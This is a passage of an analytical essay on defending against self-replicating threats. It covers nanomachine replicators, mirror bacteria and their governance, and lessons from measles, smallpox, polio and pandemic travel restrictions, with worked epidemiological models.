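For fast replicators, even an enormous stockpile adds little time. Freitas's seabed thermometers would detect replicators with a copying time of 1,000 seconds when their total mass reached 2 × 10⁷ kg, one doubling too late for the smaller stockpile to stop them. For replicators that take days to double, a response can begin weeks after the growth does and still succeed. The claim that no later response can catch up depends heavily on how fast the replicators double, and it is probably false for slow ones detected early.

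The condition also understates what the defenders need in some ways. The time to destroy an attacker includes the time to find it, and defenders stockpiled on the wrong continent will not find any. Meeting the condition exactly only stops the number of attackers from growing, so the defenders must exceed it to reduce that number. The condition assumes that a defender survives each encounter. If each defender is used up in destroying one attacker of its own mass, as in Yudkowsky's war of attrition, a stockpile of 10⁶ kg that faces 10⁷ kg of attackers is gone within 100 seconds. Freitas preferred defenders that do not copy themselves, because they add less risk to the environment, so a factory would have to replace the ones that are lost.

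Waste heat helps the defenders, first by limiting how fast replicators can multiply in any one place. Freitas put the living matter on land at about 10 kg per square metre, with about 10 megajoules of usable energy in each kilogram. A square metre could therefore supply enough energy to build one kilogram of replicators, and 10⁷ kg would need at least 10 square kilometres. If they made their last doubling there in 1,000 seconds, they would release about 50 kilowatts on every square metre, roughly fifty times as much as the midday sun, and burn the living matter they feed on. To keep doubling at that speed, they would have to spread out. This is easy for airborne replicators but hard for ones that crawl, and a population that can grow only at its edges does not grow exponentially.

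Heat limits replication much later at the global scale. If the replicators keep the warming to 4°C, they can build about 10⁸ kg per second in total, regardless of their number. Defenders that need 100 seconds per replicator could therefore contain any number of them with a stockpile of 10¹⁰ kg, or 10 million tonnes. Replicators that heated the Earth to an average of 27°C could build about five times faster. Freitas calculated that replicators with a copying time of 100 seconds would reach this higher limit at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg. The last 17 doublings would then take seven months instead of half an hour.

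So heat would give defenders months to save most of the biosphere, but it would not slow the replicators worldwide until they had outgrown both stockpiles in the example. Even if the defenders then won, a world many degrees hotter would be a bad outcome.

Shortages of materials could slow the attackers earlier. Freitas found that sulphur was the scarcest element relative to what existing nanomachine designs required, and that collecting it might make replication up to 41 times slower. At 41,000 seconds per copy, defenders with the smaller stockpile would have about two weeks instead of 6.5 hours, partly because the stockpile could also hold back 41 times as many attackers. A design that needed less sulphur could avoid much of this delay.

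Freitas concluded that in every scenario he had examined, vigilant monitoring should allow early detection and then an effective defence. This conclusion holds only if the monitoring exists and the defenders are ready, so he recommended satellite surveillance, a long research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware. He defined such artificial life as machines that forage for themselves and copy themselves.

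### Yudkowsky and Sandberg on military replicators

The estimates above mostly concern replicators that multiply in predictable ways. Yudkowsky was more worried about weapons. In a January 1999 message, Sandberg quoted him as calling active shields "a pipe dream". Yudkowsky thought they might stop malfunctioning machines, but "military red goo will win every single time". Sandberg replied that he was working on an analysis with Henrik Öhrström and that the matter looked much trickier than the earlier debate had suggested, as both effective red goo and effective immune systems had turned out to be hard to build.

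Yudkowsky gave no reason in the passage that Sandberg quoted, and "every single time" is a very strong claim. Under Freitas's condition, published a year later, a weapon designer wants a replicator that takes a long time to destroy and a short time to copy itself. Armour and disguise make a replicator harder to destroy, but they also give it more to copy, which slows it down. Yudkowsky's claim requires that the added protection always outweighs the slower copying by enough to defeat any stockpile. Sandberg's answer seems more sensible given how little anyone knew, though it doesn't guarantee that the shield would be ready first.

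Yudkowsky's concern about deliberate attack is still a good reason to doubt the reassuring parts of Freitas's analysis. An attacker might release replicators at 10,000 sites and keep them cool enough to avoid detection by satellites, neither of which would happen in an accident. In 1997 Yudkowsky had suggested moving everyone into separate space colonies before anybody released nanotechnology on Earth. That would be a global response in one sense, but it would rely on the distance between colonies instead of worldwide protection.

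### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a biological candidate that may be possible sooner than nanomachines. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. No such organism exists, and ordinary bacteria could not evolve into one, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once. But scientists might eventually create one.

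Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that the result could be disastrous. The group of 38 included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of them at first doubted that the risk was serious.

Their main concern was that immune systems might fail to recognise or clear mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host. Experiments support part of this account, showing that mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that immune cells display to each other and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Because mirror bacteria would not need special adaptations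 to each host, they might infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria could escape some of the enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses that infect bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought even a mirror bacterium with a narrower range could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm.

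If this argument is right, mirror bacteria would ruin the environment that defended places share, without having to overcome any place's defences all at once. Bacteria that persisted in soil and water would repeatedly expose people, livestock and crops. A country could give every citizen an effective drug and still lose its forests and much of its food.

Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and viruses designed to infect mirror bacteria. They thought these countermeasures very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading, mainly because nobody could deploy them widely enough across the world's ecosystems. They did expect countermeasures to offer "some limited or localized protection". So they leave open the possibility that some defended places would survive, but they deny that such places could save the rest of nature.

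Detection would also be difficult. British experts at a roundtable in January 2025 agreed that existing biological surveillance would miss mirror organisms because it recognises only molecules of the natural form, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). Some current antibiotics could treat an infection, but nobody could use them on whole ecosystems. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly concludes that new drugs and vaccines for people should be possible, though extremely difficult to develop and distribute in time, but that protecting all the affected species and the environment would probably be impossible.

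### Doubts about the warning

The reversed chemistry that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it less harmful. The experts at the British roundtable said it might be unable to invade cells or cause some of the usual effects of disease, but they did not know how far this would offset its ability to evade immunity. They added that even limited growth inside a body could do damage, since the bacteria would take up oxygen, nutrients and space, somewhat as a cancer does.

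Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China who develops mirror molecules, made the fullest case against restricting research now. He argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are well beyond present science, since researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He also questioned how well a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. Citing a response by Ratmir Derda and others to the 2024 warning, he argued that bacteria contain complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone.

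Derda, a chemical biologist at the University of Alberta, went further. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reported that Derda told *Nature* some organisms already use mirror-image sugars and the human body has evolved to detect them.

This is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would be invisible to immune systems, but it does not show that the body could kill them once it detected them, or that plants and insects could. Experiments with mirror molecules could settle part of the question without anyone making a mirror organism, and Adamala and colleagues recommended such research. For now, the claim that mirror bacteria could overwhelm the biosphere is plausible but unproven. Because the damage might be permanent, even a fairly small probability that the claim is true would justify great caution.

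Estimates differ on how soon anyone could create mirror life. Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this ability was probably at least a decade away, and WHO repeated this in February 2026. The experts at the British roundtable leaned towards "at least decades", but did not rule out a breakthrough that would make it possible sooner. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) gave a range of ten to 30 years.

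### Preventing the first mirror organism

Most of these groups doubt that any defence could cover the biosphere, so they have concentrated on preventing anyone from creating the organism. Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A later statement signed by researchers, funders and policymakers took a similar position. Some of the signatories added in Think Global Health that self-restraint among scientists would not be enough. They found it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from misusing the technology once it was feasible.

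If the defence is to prevent mirror life from being created, the gap is an unguarded laboratory rather than an undefended place. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) aims to prevent creation "by anyone, anywhere" and calls prevention the only reliable defence. This is a weakest-link task, because one laboratory could undo the restraint of all the others. It also resembles the situation in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which some discovery would by default devastate civilisation. But guarding the laboratories that could attempt to create mirror life is still much more practical than guarding every field and forest.

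Zhu and the RAND researchers disagree about when to act. Zhu proposed a checkpoint for when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He expected governments to have time after that to write better-informed rules, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. In the meantime, researchers could develop tools such as mirror enzymes that detect and break down mirror organisms. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the RAND report, there would be few reliable warning signs, and containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

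Zhu's checkpoint would work if the remaining steps were slow and visible, but it would fail if another technical advance made them quick or if a laboratory worked in secret. Restricting research too early could also hold back useful, long-lasting drugs made from mirror molecules that cannot copy themselves. Almost everybody in the debate wants that research to continue, but they disagree about where to draw the line between useful molecules and steps towards an organism. At a meeting in Geneva, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear and narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (March 2026) also favours red lines and suggests a dedicated global forum to define them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (October 2026) supports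 both global rules and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

Several funders in the United States have ruled out paying for work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026 the American government published a policy that prohibits several kinds of dangerous biological research, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, as Wain-Hobson (2026) noted in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The policy works by withholding federal money. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) about the dispute over these rules, noted in September that no government had yet banned such research by law. Congress would have to approve controls on privately funded work in the United States, so a private laboratory there could still try to create a mirror organism without breaking any law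 written to stop it.

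## How much coverage stops the spread

Nobody can measure how many gaps a defence against mirror bacteria or nanomachines could tolerate, because neither threat exists. Epidemiologists have studied the same question for human diseases for about a century, and a short formula gives a good first estimate.

### Critical coverage

Let R0 be the reproduction number when nobody has any defence. Suppose that a share v of the population receives a vaccine, and that it fully protects a fraction E of those who receive it. Then v × E of the people a case would have infected are immune, and each case causes on average

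R = R0 × (1 − v × E)

new infections. Setting R to 1 and solving for v gives the critical coverage:

v = (1 − 1/R0) ÷ E

*Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* uses this formula, as does most vaccine planning. If R0 is 3, two out of three potential infections have to fail, so 67% of people must be immune. Measles is far more contagious, and *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks* gives its R0 as between 12 and 18, so between 92% and 94% must be immune. Vaccine coverage must be even higher, because no vaccine works for everyone.

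| R0 | Share who must be immune | Critical coverage if the vaccine is 97% effective | Critical coverage if it is 80% effective |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 67% | 69% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% | Not achievable |
| 12 | 92% | 95% | Not achievable |
| 18 | 94% | 97% | Not achievable |

Worldwide coverage is not always necessary, and the last column shows that it is not always sufficient either. If R0 is 6 and everybody on Earth receives a vaccine that is 80% effective, a fifth of them are still unprotected and R is 1.2, so the disease spreads anyway. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* includes calculations for measles viruses with an R0 as high as 60. With a vaccine that is 95% effective, even full coverage cannot stop the spread once R0 passes 20.

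Below these limits, a defence can leave some people out because the people around them block the routes an infection would take to reach them. Topley and Wilson showed this in 1923 by exposing cages of mice to a bacterium, as *Global control of COVID-19* recounts. About 97% died in cages where none were immunised, and 33% in cages where all were. If immunity helped only the mouse that had it, about 76% should have died in a cage where one third were immunised, but 57% did.

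### Clustered gaps

The formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so each case meets immune and susceptible people in the same proportions as in the whole population. But people who refuse or miss vaccines tend to live near each other and send their children to the same schools.

Suppose a disease with an R0 of 15 enters a country of a million people, 95% of whom are immune. If the other 50,000 are spread evenly through the population, R is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Suppose instead that 900,000 people live in communities where 99% are immune, and the remaining 100,000 live in communities where only 59% are. The national average is still 95%, but if people in the second group mostly meet each other, R among them is 15 × 0.41, or about 6.

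Average vaccination coverage for measles, mumps and rubella in the Netherlands is among the highest in Europe, yet the country has had repeated outbreaks of all three. *Social clustering of unvaccinated children in schools in the Netherlands* links these outbreaks to a school system that lets parents found and choose schools according to their convictions, which concentrates unvaccinated children in some schools.

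*The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* simulated measles in California, varying coverage and clustering separately and running each combination 256 times. With the least clustering, 80% coverage kept every run under control. Keeping every run under control at all levels of clustering took about 95%. The 80% is below the formula's threshold for measles, probably because the simulated health workers also traced the contacts of each case. A quick response can apparently make up for some missing protection, which became important against smallpox.

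*Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* found that clustering matters most in countries close to elimination. This makes sense, since a country with 60% coverage will have outbreaks however its gaps are arranged. The paper recommends that countries with high coverage set local targets instead of a national one.

### Measles in 2025 and 2026

WHO recommends 95% coverage with two doses of measles vaccine, but in 2025 only 84% of children received a first dose and 77% a second, according to The Jakarta Post's *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters* (2026). WHO estimates that there were 9.8 million measles cases and 72,000 deaths that year, down from 37.8 million cases in 2000. So coverage below the critical level has still prevented much disease, but 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks.

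Libnanews' *Rougeole* (2026) reports that WHO's South-East Asia region had about 4.6 million measles cases, 47% of the world total, despite vaccine coverage of 96% for the first dose and 93% for the second. This is weaker evidence for clustering than it looks, because the region has a very large population and the coverage figures describe only young children, while people of all ages catch measles. But about 1.1 million infants there missed the first dose in 2025, and a high average doesn't show where they live.

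The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that 92.4% of the children who started kindergarten in the United States in 2025–2026 had received the measles vaccine, down from 95.2% six years earlier. If the vaccine is 97% effective, the share of new kindergartners who could catch measles rose from 7.7% to 10.4%, an increase of about a third. With an R0 of 12 and even mixing, that would raise R from 0.92 to 1.24. This is only a rough guide, since kindergartners are a small part of the population, but it shows that a small drop in coverage can push R above 1 when a country is already close to the threshold.

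On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization, the regional arm of WHO, withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia because the same strain had circulated in each for at least 12 months. The United States had 6,039 confirmed cases in 2026 by 24 November. More than 1,500 came from an outbreak in Pennsylvania, which Hindustan Times' *US and Mexico lose long-standing measles elimination status as disease spreads* (2026) describes as the country's largest of 2026.

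The American defence has failed by the strictest standard of success. But fewer than one American in 50,000 has had a confirmed case of measles this year, so most people in well-vaccinated places have stayed safe while the disease spread where fewer people are vaccinated. Outbreaks in those places can be deadly. Of the 29 people known to have died of measles in the Americas in 2025, 22 were indigenous, according to PAHO (2026).

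### A defended region beside an undefended one

Measles usually spreads from a poorly vaccinated community into a better vaccinated one only to a limited extent. A simple model shows when that would remain true of other replicators. Region A has defences that hold R at 0.5. Region B has none, and R there is 3. Each case also causes an average of 0.1 cases in the other region. From one generation of infections to the next,

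new cases in A = 0.5 × (cases in A) + 0.1 × (cases in B)

new cases in B = 0.1 × (cases in A) + 3 × (cases in B)

The table starts with a single case in B.

| Generation | New cases in A | New cases in B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 |
| 6 | 29 | 734 |
| 8 | 264 | 6,621 |
| 10 | 2,386 | 59,745 |

A's defences help, since A has only about 4% as many cases as B. An outbreak in A alone would soon die out, but infections spreading from B make the number of cases in A triple every generation, as it does in B.

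Stronger defences in A would barely change this. If A stopped all spread within its borders, it would still catch enough infections from B to have 3.3% as many cases as B, and the world total would still triple each generation. R in B must fall below 0.98 for the world total to shrink, which a fully effective vaccine would achieve at about 67% coverage. Once A has a decent defence, it gains much more by helping B than by strengthening that defence further. Border controls that cut infections between the regions to a tenth would also cut A's cases to a tenth, but would delay A's outbreak by only about two generations.

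The model lets an outbreak grow without limit, but a real outbreak eventually runs out of people to infect. Suppose B has a million people. A disease with an R of 3 would infect about 940,000 of them. They would cause 94,000 infections in A, each of which would lead to one more on average before its spread died out, for a total of about 188,000. If A has ten million people, that is less than 2% of them. If B instead has 100 million people, the same arithmetic gives nearly 19 million cases in A, almost twice its population.

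That cannot happen, and the actual outcome depends on the kind of defence A has. If R is 0.5 because 83% of the people in A have had a fully effective vaccine, those people stay immune however many cases arrive, so at worst the other 1.7 million all fall ill. If R is 0.5 because teams find and isolate each case, the teams might manage 94,000 arrivals, but they would fall behind with several million, and R in A would rise towards 3. Freitas's stockpiled nanomachines are more like the teams than the vaccine, because a given mass of them can hold back only a limited number of attackers at once.

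A's safety therefore depends on whether growth in B has a limit low enough for A's defences to handle. For a human disease, the limit is the number of people in B who can catch it. For a replicator that could feed on any living matter, it might be B's whole biosphere, the case that worried Yudkowsky.

### Spread between places has its own threshold

The model also allows a tenth of a case to spread the infection. In reality, the infection reaches a new place only if at least one person carries it there, and a single carrier may not start an outbreak.

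Alessandro Vespignani and Vittoria Colizza, who study how epidemics spread through networks, modelled disease in many populations linked by travel. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (2007) identifies two thresholds. A disease grows within a population if R0 is above 1. It spreads through the whole set of populations only if R\*, the average number of new populations that each infected population infects, is also above 1.

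A disease with an R0 of 1.5 might infect 500 people in a village before it runs out of hosts. If one in 500 of them travels to another village while infectious, each infected village sends out one carrier on average. In a simple model, a single carrier starts an outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0, which here is one third. R\*, the average number of villages that each infected village infects, is then about 0.33, and the disease dies out after reaching a few villages, even though none of them has any defence. If five carriers left each village, R\* would be about 1.7 and the disease could spread across the whole region. The closer R0 is to 1, the more travel a disease needs to spread this way.

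The pattern of connections matters too. *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (2008) compared a network of fairly similar places with one in which a few hubs had very many connections. The hubs lowered the threshold, so less travel was enough to cause a worldwide epidemic. An undefended airport city is therefore a much more serious gap than an undefended island with the same number of people.

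These results weaken the claim that one undefended place is enough to let a replicator spread, mainly for replicators that use up their hosts and stop. A replicator that kept growing in the first village would keep sending out carriers, and eventually one of them would establish it elsewhere. R\* also offers little reassurance about replicators that drift on the wind.

### How smallpox ended

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and the campaign relied on finding cases as well as vaccinating people. A vaccine had existed since Edward Jenner's time, more than 175 years before the disease was gone. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the campaign's official history, explains that the vaccine had not been enough because many governments could not sustain the effort and vaccinations often failed, especially in warm climates.

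WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, aiming to vaccinate 80% of people. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes how teams in West Africa used jet injector guns to vaccinate crowds at collection points. The guns were fast but cumbersome to take from house to house, so anyone who did not come to a collection point was likely to be missed.

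The American doctor William Foege was working on the smallpox campaign in Nigeria when he ran short of vaccine. He used what he had only in villages that reported cases. He told PRI (2013) that his team was surprised when the disease disappeared within weeks, after they had vaccinated a small fraction of the population. The method worked partly because smallpox was much less contagious than many experts had believed. It usually passed between people who spent a long time face to face, so the people at risk were easy to identify.

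Some of Foege's colleagues concluded that mass vaccination should stop. D. A. Henderson, who led the WHO campaign, recalled in Healio (2013) that there were also arguments for continuing it, including that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967. We cannot tell from the record how much each method contributed, because most countries used both.

Background immunity and searching for outbreaks also reinforce each other. Suppose each case of a disease would infect four people without any defence. If vaccination has made 60% of people immune, this number, R, falls to 1.6. If searchers then find 80% of outbreaks and prevent half of the infections those outbreaks would have caused, R falls by 40% to 0.96 and the disease dies out. Without background immunity, the same searchers would only reduce R from 4 to 2.4, and they would have to prevent more than 75% of all infections to make the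 disease die out.

By September 1973, mass vaccination and fairly simple containment had stopped smallpox in all but five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. In the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, Fenner and colleagues (1988) write that the disease persisted in India, although a high share of people were immune, because the population was dense and health staff often suppressed reports of cases. Smallpox also travelled further there than in Africa. Investigators traced the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974 and 1975, and 18% had come from outside the state. In Ethiopia, only 2% had come from outside the province.

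The campaign responded by searching more intensively. More than 120,000 Indian health workers went from village to village, each visiting one to three a day so they could cover a whole state in seven to ten days. They showed people a picture of a child with smallpox and asked whether they had seen anyone like that. They repeated the search every four to eight weeks in the worst areas and every two or three months in areas thought to be free of the disease. From autumn 1974 they went to every house and advertised a reward for reporting a case.

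Supervisors of the first Indian search reported that it had reached 90% of villages, but independent teams found that it had reached fewer than half. Assessors then visited a sample of places after each later search, and an area had to repeat the search if it had missed more than 15% of its villages. The campaign later tightened this limit to 10%. The assessors deliberately chose villages that were remote, very poor or full of migrants. This was sensible because repeated searches can miss the same places each time. Three searches that each reach 85% of villages leave only about one village in 300 unvisited if they miss villages at random, but 15% if they always miss the same ones.

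When searchers found a case, a team isolated the patient, usually at home, and vaccinated the people nearby. Hospitals, which campaign workers came to call "smallpox transmission hospitals", often made outbreaks worse because staff and visitors were frequently unvaccinated. The last person to catch endemic smallpox, in 1977, was an unvaccinated hospital employee.

In Africa and South America, even hurried vaccination around an outbreak usually ended it, although one or more further generations of cases might occur first.

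The search for cases had to reach nearly every place where smallpox might still be spreading, including places that seemed free of it. Countries that had been free for years could rely on their doctors to notice a case. Protection had to be fairly high in general and very high for a few weeks around each case, but it never had to be worldwide. This supports a defence with worldwide sensing and local protection, at least against a replicator that, like smallpox, is slow and easy to see. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an unmistakable rash, and no animals carried it.

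### Why polio has been harder

Wild polio remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Types 2 and 3 of the virus are gone, so only type 1 still circulates.

| Cases of wild polio | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (to 25 October) |
| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 12 (to 4 December) |

The Afghan figures come from ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), and Pakistan's latest count comes from Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, so the campaign there has eliminated almost all cases. Polio still spreads in southern Afghanistan and in the south of Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, particularly around Bannu, where security restrictions keep vaccinators away from some children.

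The Taliban stopped house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2024. Vaccinators now work from mosques and other fixed sites, which many families cannot reach, according to VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026). The ban is probably not the only reason polio cases have doubled this year. Malnutrition and a shortage of women vaccinators may also have contributed.

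Polio would be hard to find even with full access, because most infected people show no sign of it. By the usual estimate, about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. If each infected person infects three others (R = 3), the total passes 200 within five generations of the first infection. The first paralysed child is therefore a sign that the virus has already spread widely, and vaccinating that child's neighbours will miss most of the people who carry it. With smallpox, a team that found a patient could trace nearly everyone the patient might have infected.

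Paralysis also has other causes. Afghanistan investigated 4,325 cases of sudden paralysis in roughly the first seven months of 2026 and found that wild polio had caused 19 of them, as Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reports.

Health workers therefore test sewage as well. Over the same period, Pakistan found wild polio in 118 sewage samples while recording only three cases. Sewage testing improves sensing coverage a great deal, but it identifies the district with the virus, not the household, so vaccinators must treat the whole district. Defenders need much wider protection when a replicator is hard to detect. Pakistan's campaign for mid-December 2026, for example, aims to reach more than 45 million children in a country with 12 known cases this year.

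The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can pass from child to child. Where few children are immune, it can keep spreading and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. WHO (2026) counted 227 people paralysed in 2025 by vaccine-derived strains of type 2 alone, compared with 52 by wild polio. The vaccine is still well worth using, since it has prevented far more paralysis than it has caused. But it shows that a defence that copies itself can become a threat where coverage is low, which gives some support to Freitas, who wanted defenders that could not copy themselves.

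When a WHO committee met in May 2026, the global targets were to end endemic wild polio in 2026 and outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus by 2028. Pakistan confirmed its twelfth case on 4 December, so the first target looks almost certain to be missed.

### Elimination and eradication

Polio can be eradicated only if transmission stops everywhere, so the parts of southern Afghanistan and Bannu that vaccinators cannot reach are enough to prevent eradication. Eradicating a disease is very valuable, though, because countries can then stop vaccinating against it, as they could with smallpox. A country that has only eliminated measles within its borders must keep its coverage high indefinitely.

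Destroying every copy of a designed replicator would not make it safe to take down the defences if someone could build it again from stored instructions. Defenders might then have to keep up a permanent effort, like the one against measles.

A country can eliminate a disease that is still common elsewhere, as long as R at home stays below 1. One imported case leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases, including the imported one. That is two cases if R is 0.5, ten if R is 0.9 and a hundred if R is 0.99. A country with R just below 1 may therefore have large outbreaks without losing its elimination status, as long as none lasts a year.

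At the end of 2025, 95 countries had eliminated measles, while others still had millions of cases. Eleven of that year's major outbreaks were in countries that had already eliminated the disease. So most of the 95 appear to have controlled measles without waiting for the rest of the world to eliminate it. But PAHO (2025) warns that the virus will keep returning to the Americas until every region is free of it.

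Inside a country, elimination depends much more on the least-vaccinated communities. PAHO (2025) asks for 95% coverage "across all communities, without exception", because a single poorly vaccinated group, if large enough, can keep a strain circulating for a year. Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025 after an outbreak of more than 5,000 cases. *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025) quotes a statement by the country's public health agency that the outbreak had spread mainly within under-vaccinated communities. Canada declared the outbreak over in October 2026, but it must go 12 months without transmission before it can regain its status.

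## Whether a protected region can hold out

A country that has eliminated measles can tolerate imported cases because most of its people are immune. Nobody is immune to a new pathogen, so a protected region must at first rely on keeping it out. How long that works depends on how fast the disease spreads elsewhere and on what happens when an infected traveller gets past the border.

### How much time a barrier buys

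Suppose cases abroad double every three days, and the number of infected travellers rises in proportion. If a country stops 99% of them, it will let in as many as it would have without the barrier only once there are 100 times as many cases abroad. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days. In general,

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of infected travellers who get through)

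| Share of arrivals blocked | Delay if the threat doubles every 1,000 seconds | Every 3 days | Every 30 days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 17 minutes | 3 days | 30 days |
| 90% | 55 minutes | 10 days | 100 days |
| 99% | 1.8 hours | 20 days | 199 days |
| 99.9% | 2.8 hours | 30 days | 299 days |

Every tenfold cut in arrivals gives a region the same extra time, but each is probably harder than the last. A country that already stops 90% of infected travellers must catch nine in ten of those it currently misses to reach 99%.

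Screening for symptoms falls well short of this. Caley, Becker and Philp (2007), in *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, modelled a pandemic that starts in a region of five million people, from which 400 people a day fly to another country. They assumed symptoms appear two days after infection and the journey takes 12 hours. Even if screeners at both airports caught every traveller with symptoms, they would miss 26% of infected travellers if R were 1.5, and 59% if R were 3.5. The share is higher in the faster epidemic because more of the infected travellers have only just caught the disease.

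The table shows how long the second country would take to reach 20 infectious people at once, counting from the day the pandemic was identified. The measures aimed at travellers are masks, prompt reporting of symptoms, and quarantine for everyone on a flight with a detected case.

| Measures | Median delay if R is 1.5 | Median delay if R is 3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57 days | 17 days |
| Measures aimed at travellers | 79 days | 20 days |
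| 10 travellers a day instead of 400 | 83 days | 24 days |
| Both | 74% chance that no epidemic ever arrives | 26 days |

The 74% is the only result in which the barrier may hold permanently. It depends on the assumption that the epidemic stays in the region where it started and eventually ends there. If the disease reached other countries, travellers could bring it from there too.

### Travel restrictions in 2009 and 2020

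Researchers have also modelled two real pandemics. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, studied the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which began in Mexico. Their model divided the world into 3,362 populations and moved people between them according to flight and commuting data. They set R0 at 1.75 because that value best reproduced the order in which countries found their first cases.

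After the international alert, air travel to and from Mexico fell by about 40%. In the model, this delayed the first case in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks, which might help hospitals prepare but is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

In *Outbreak to pandemic*, Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) used a similar model for COVID-19. They fitted it to the cases that travellers had carried out of China, which gave an R0 of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days. China stopped travel out of Wuhan on 23 January 2020. According to the model, the rest of mainland China already had about 7,500 infections by then, so the ban delayed the epidemic there by only three to five days.

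The ban helped other countries more. In early February they received 77% fewer infected travellers from mainland China than they would have without it. By the delay formula, a cut of that size gives a delay of about nine days. But in the model, the number of exported cases started to rise again within two or three weeks, as the disease grew in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

Chinazzi and colleagues then combined cuts in travel to and from China with measures that reduced transmission inside China. They estimated how many infected travellers a day other countries would be receiving by 1 March:

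| Cut in travel | No reduction in transmission | Transmission 25% lower |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 170 | 26 |
| 90% | 35 | 5 |

With the smaller travel cut in place, reducing transmission in China by a quarter protected other countries slightly better than raising the travel cut to 90%. As in the two-region model, helping the source region can protect other regions more than tightening border controls.

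### When a delay is enough

A delay is valuable if the region can use it to prepare a better defence. Suppose a vaccine will be ready in 300 days. If cases abroad double every 30 days, they can grow about a thousandfold, and stopping 99.9% of infected travellers would roughly offset that growth. If cases double every three days, the same wait allows 100 doublings, which no barrier could offset, although the epidemic would run out of people to infect long before then.

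For an epidemic that runs its course, a region's chance of escaping depends on the total number of infected people who try to enter. Suppose 10,000 do, and R inside the region is 1.5, so each has about a one in three chance of starting a large outbreak. A barrier that stops 99% of them lets in 100 people, which makes a large outbreak practically certain. To have a 90% chance of escaping, the region would have to stop about 99.997%.

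If the region also holds R at 0.5 inside its borders, there will be about 200 cases in total, including the 100 people who get in, and no epidemic. A fairly leaky barrier can therefore work if R is below 1, but it must be close to perfect if R is above 1. Caley and colleagues similarly concluded that, unless international travel virtually stops, a country can avoid an epidemic only if it gets its own R below 1 or the disease is eliminated at its source.

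### American Samoa in 1918

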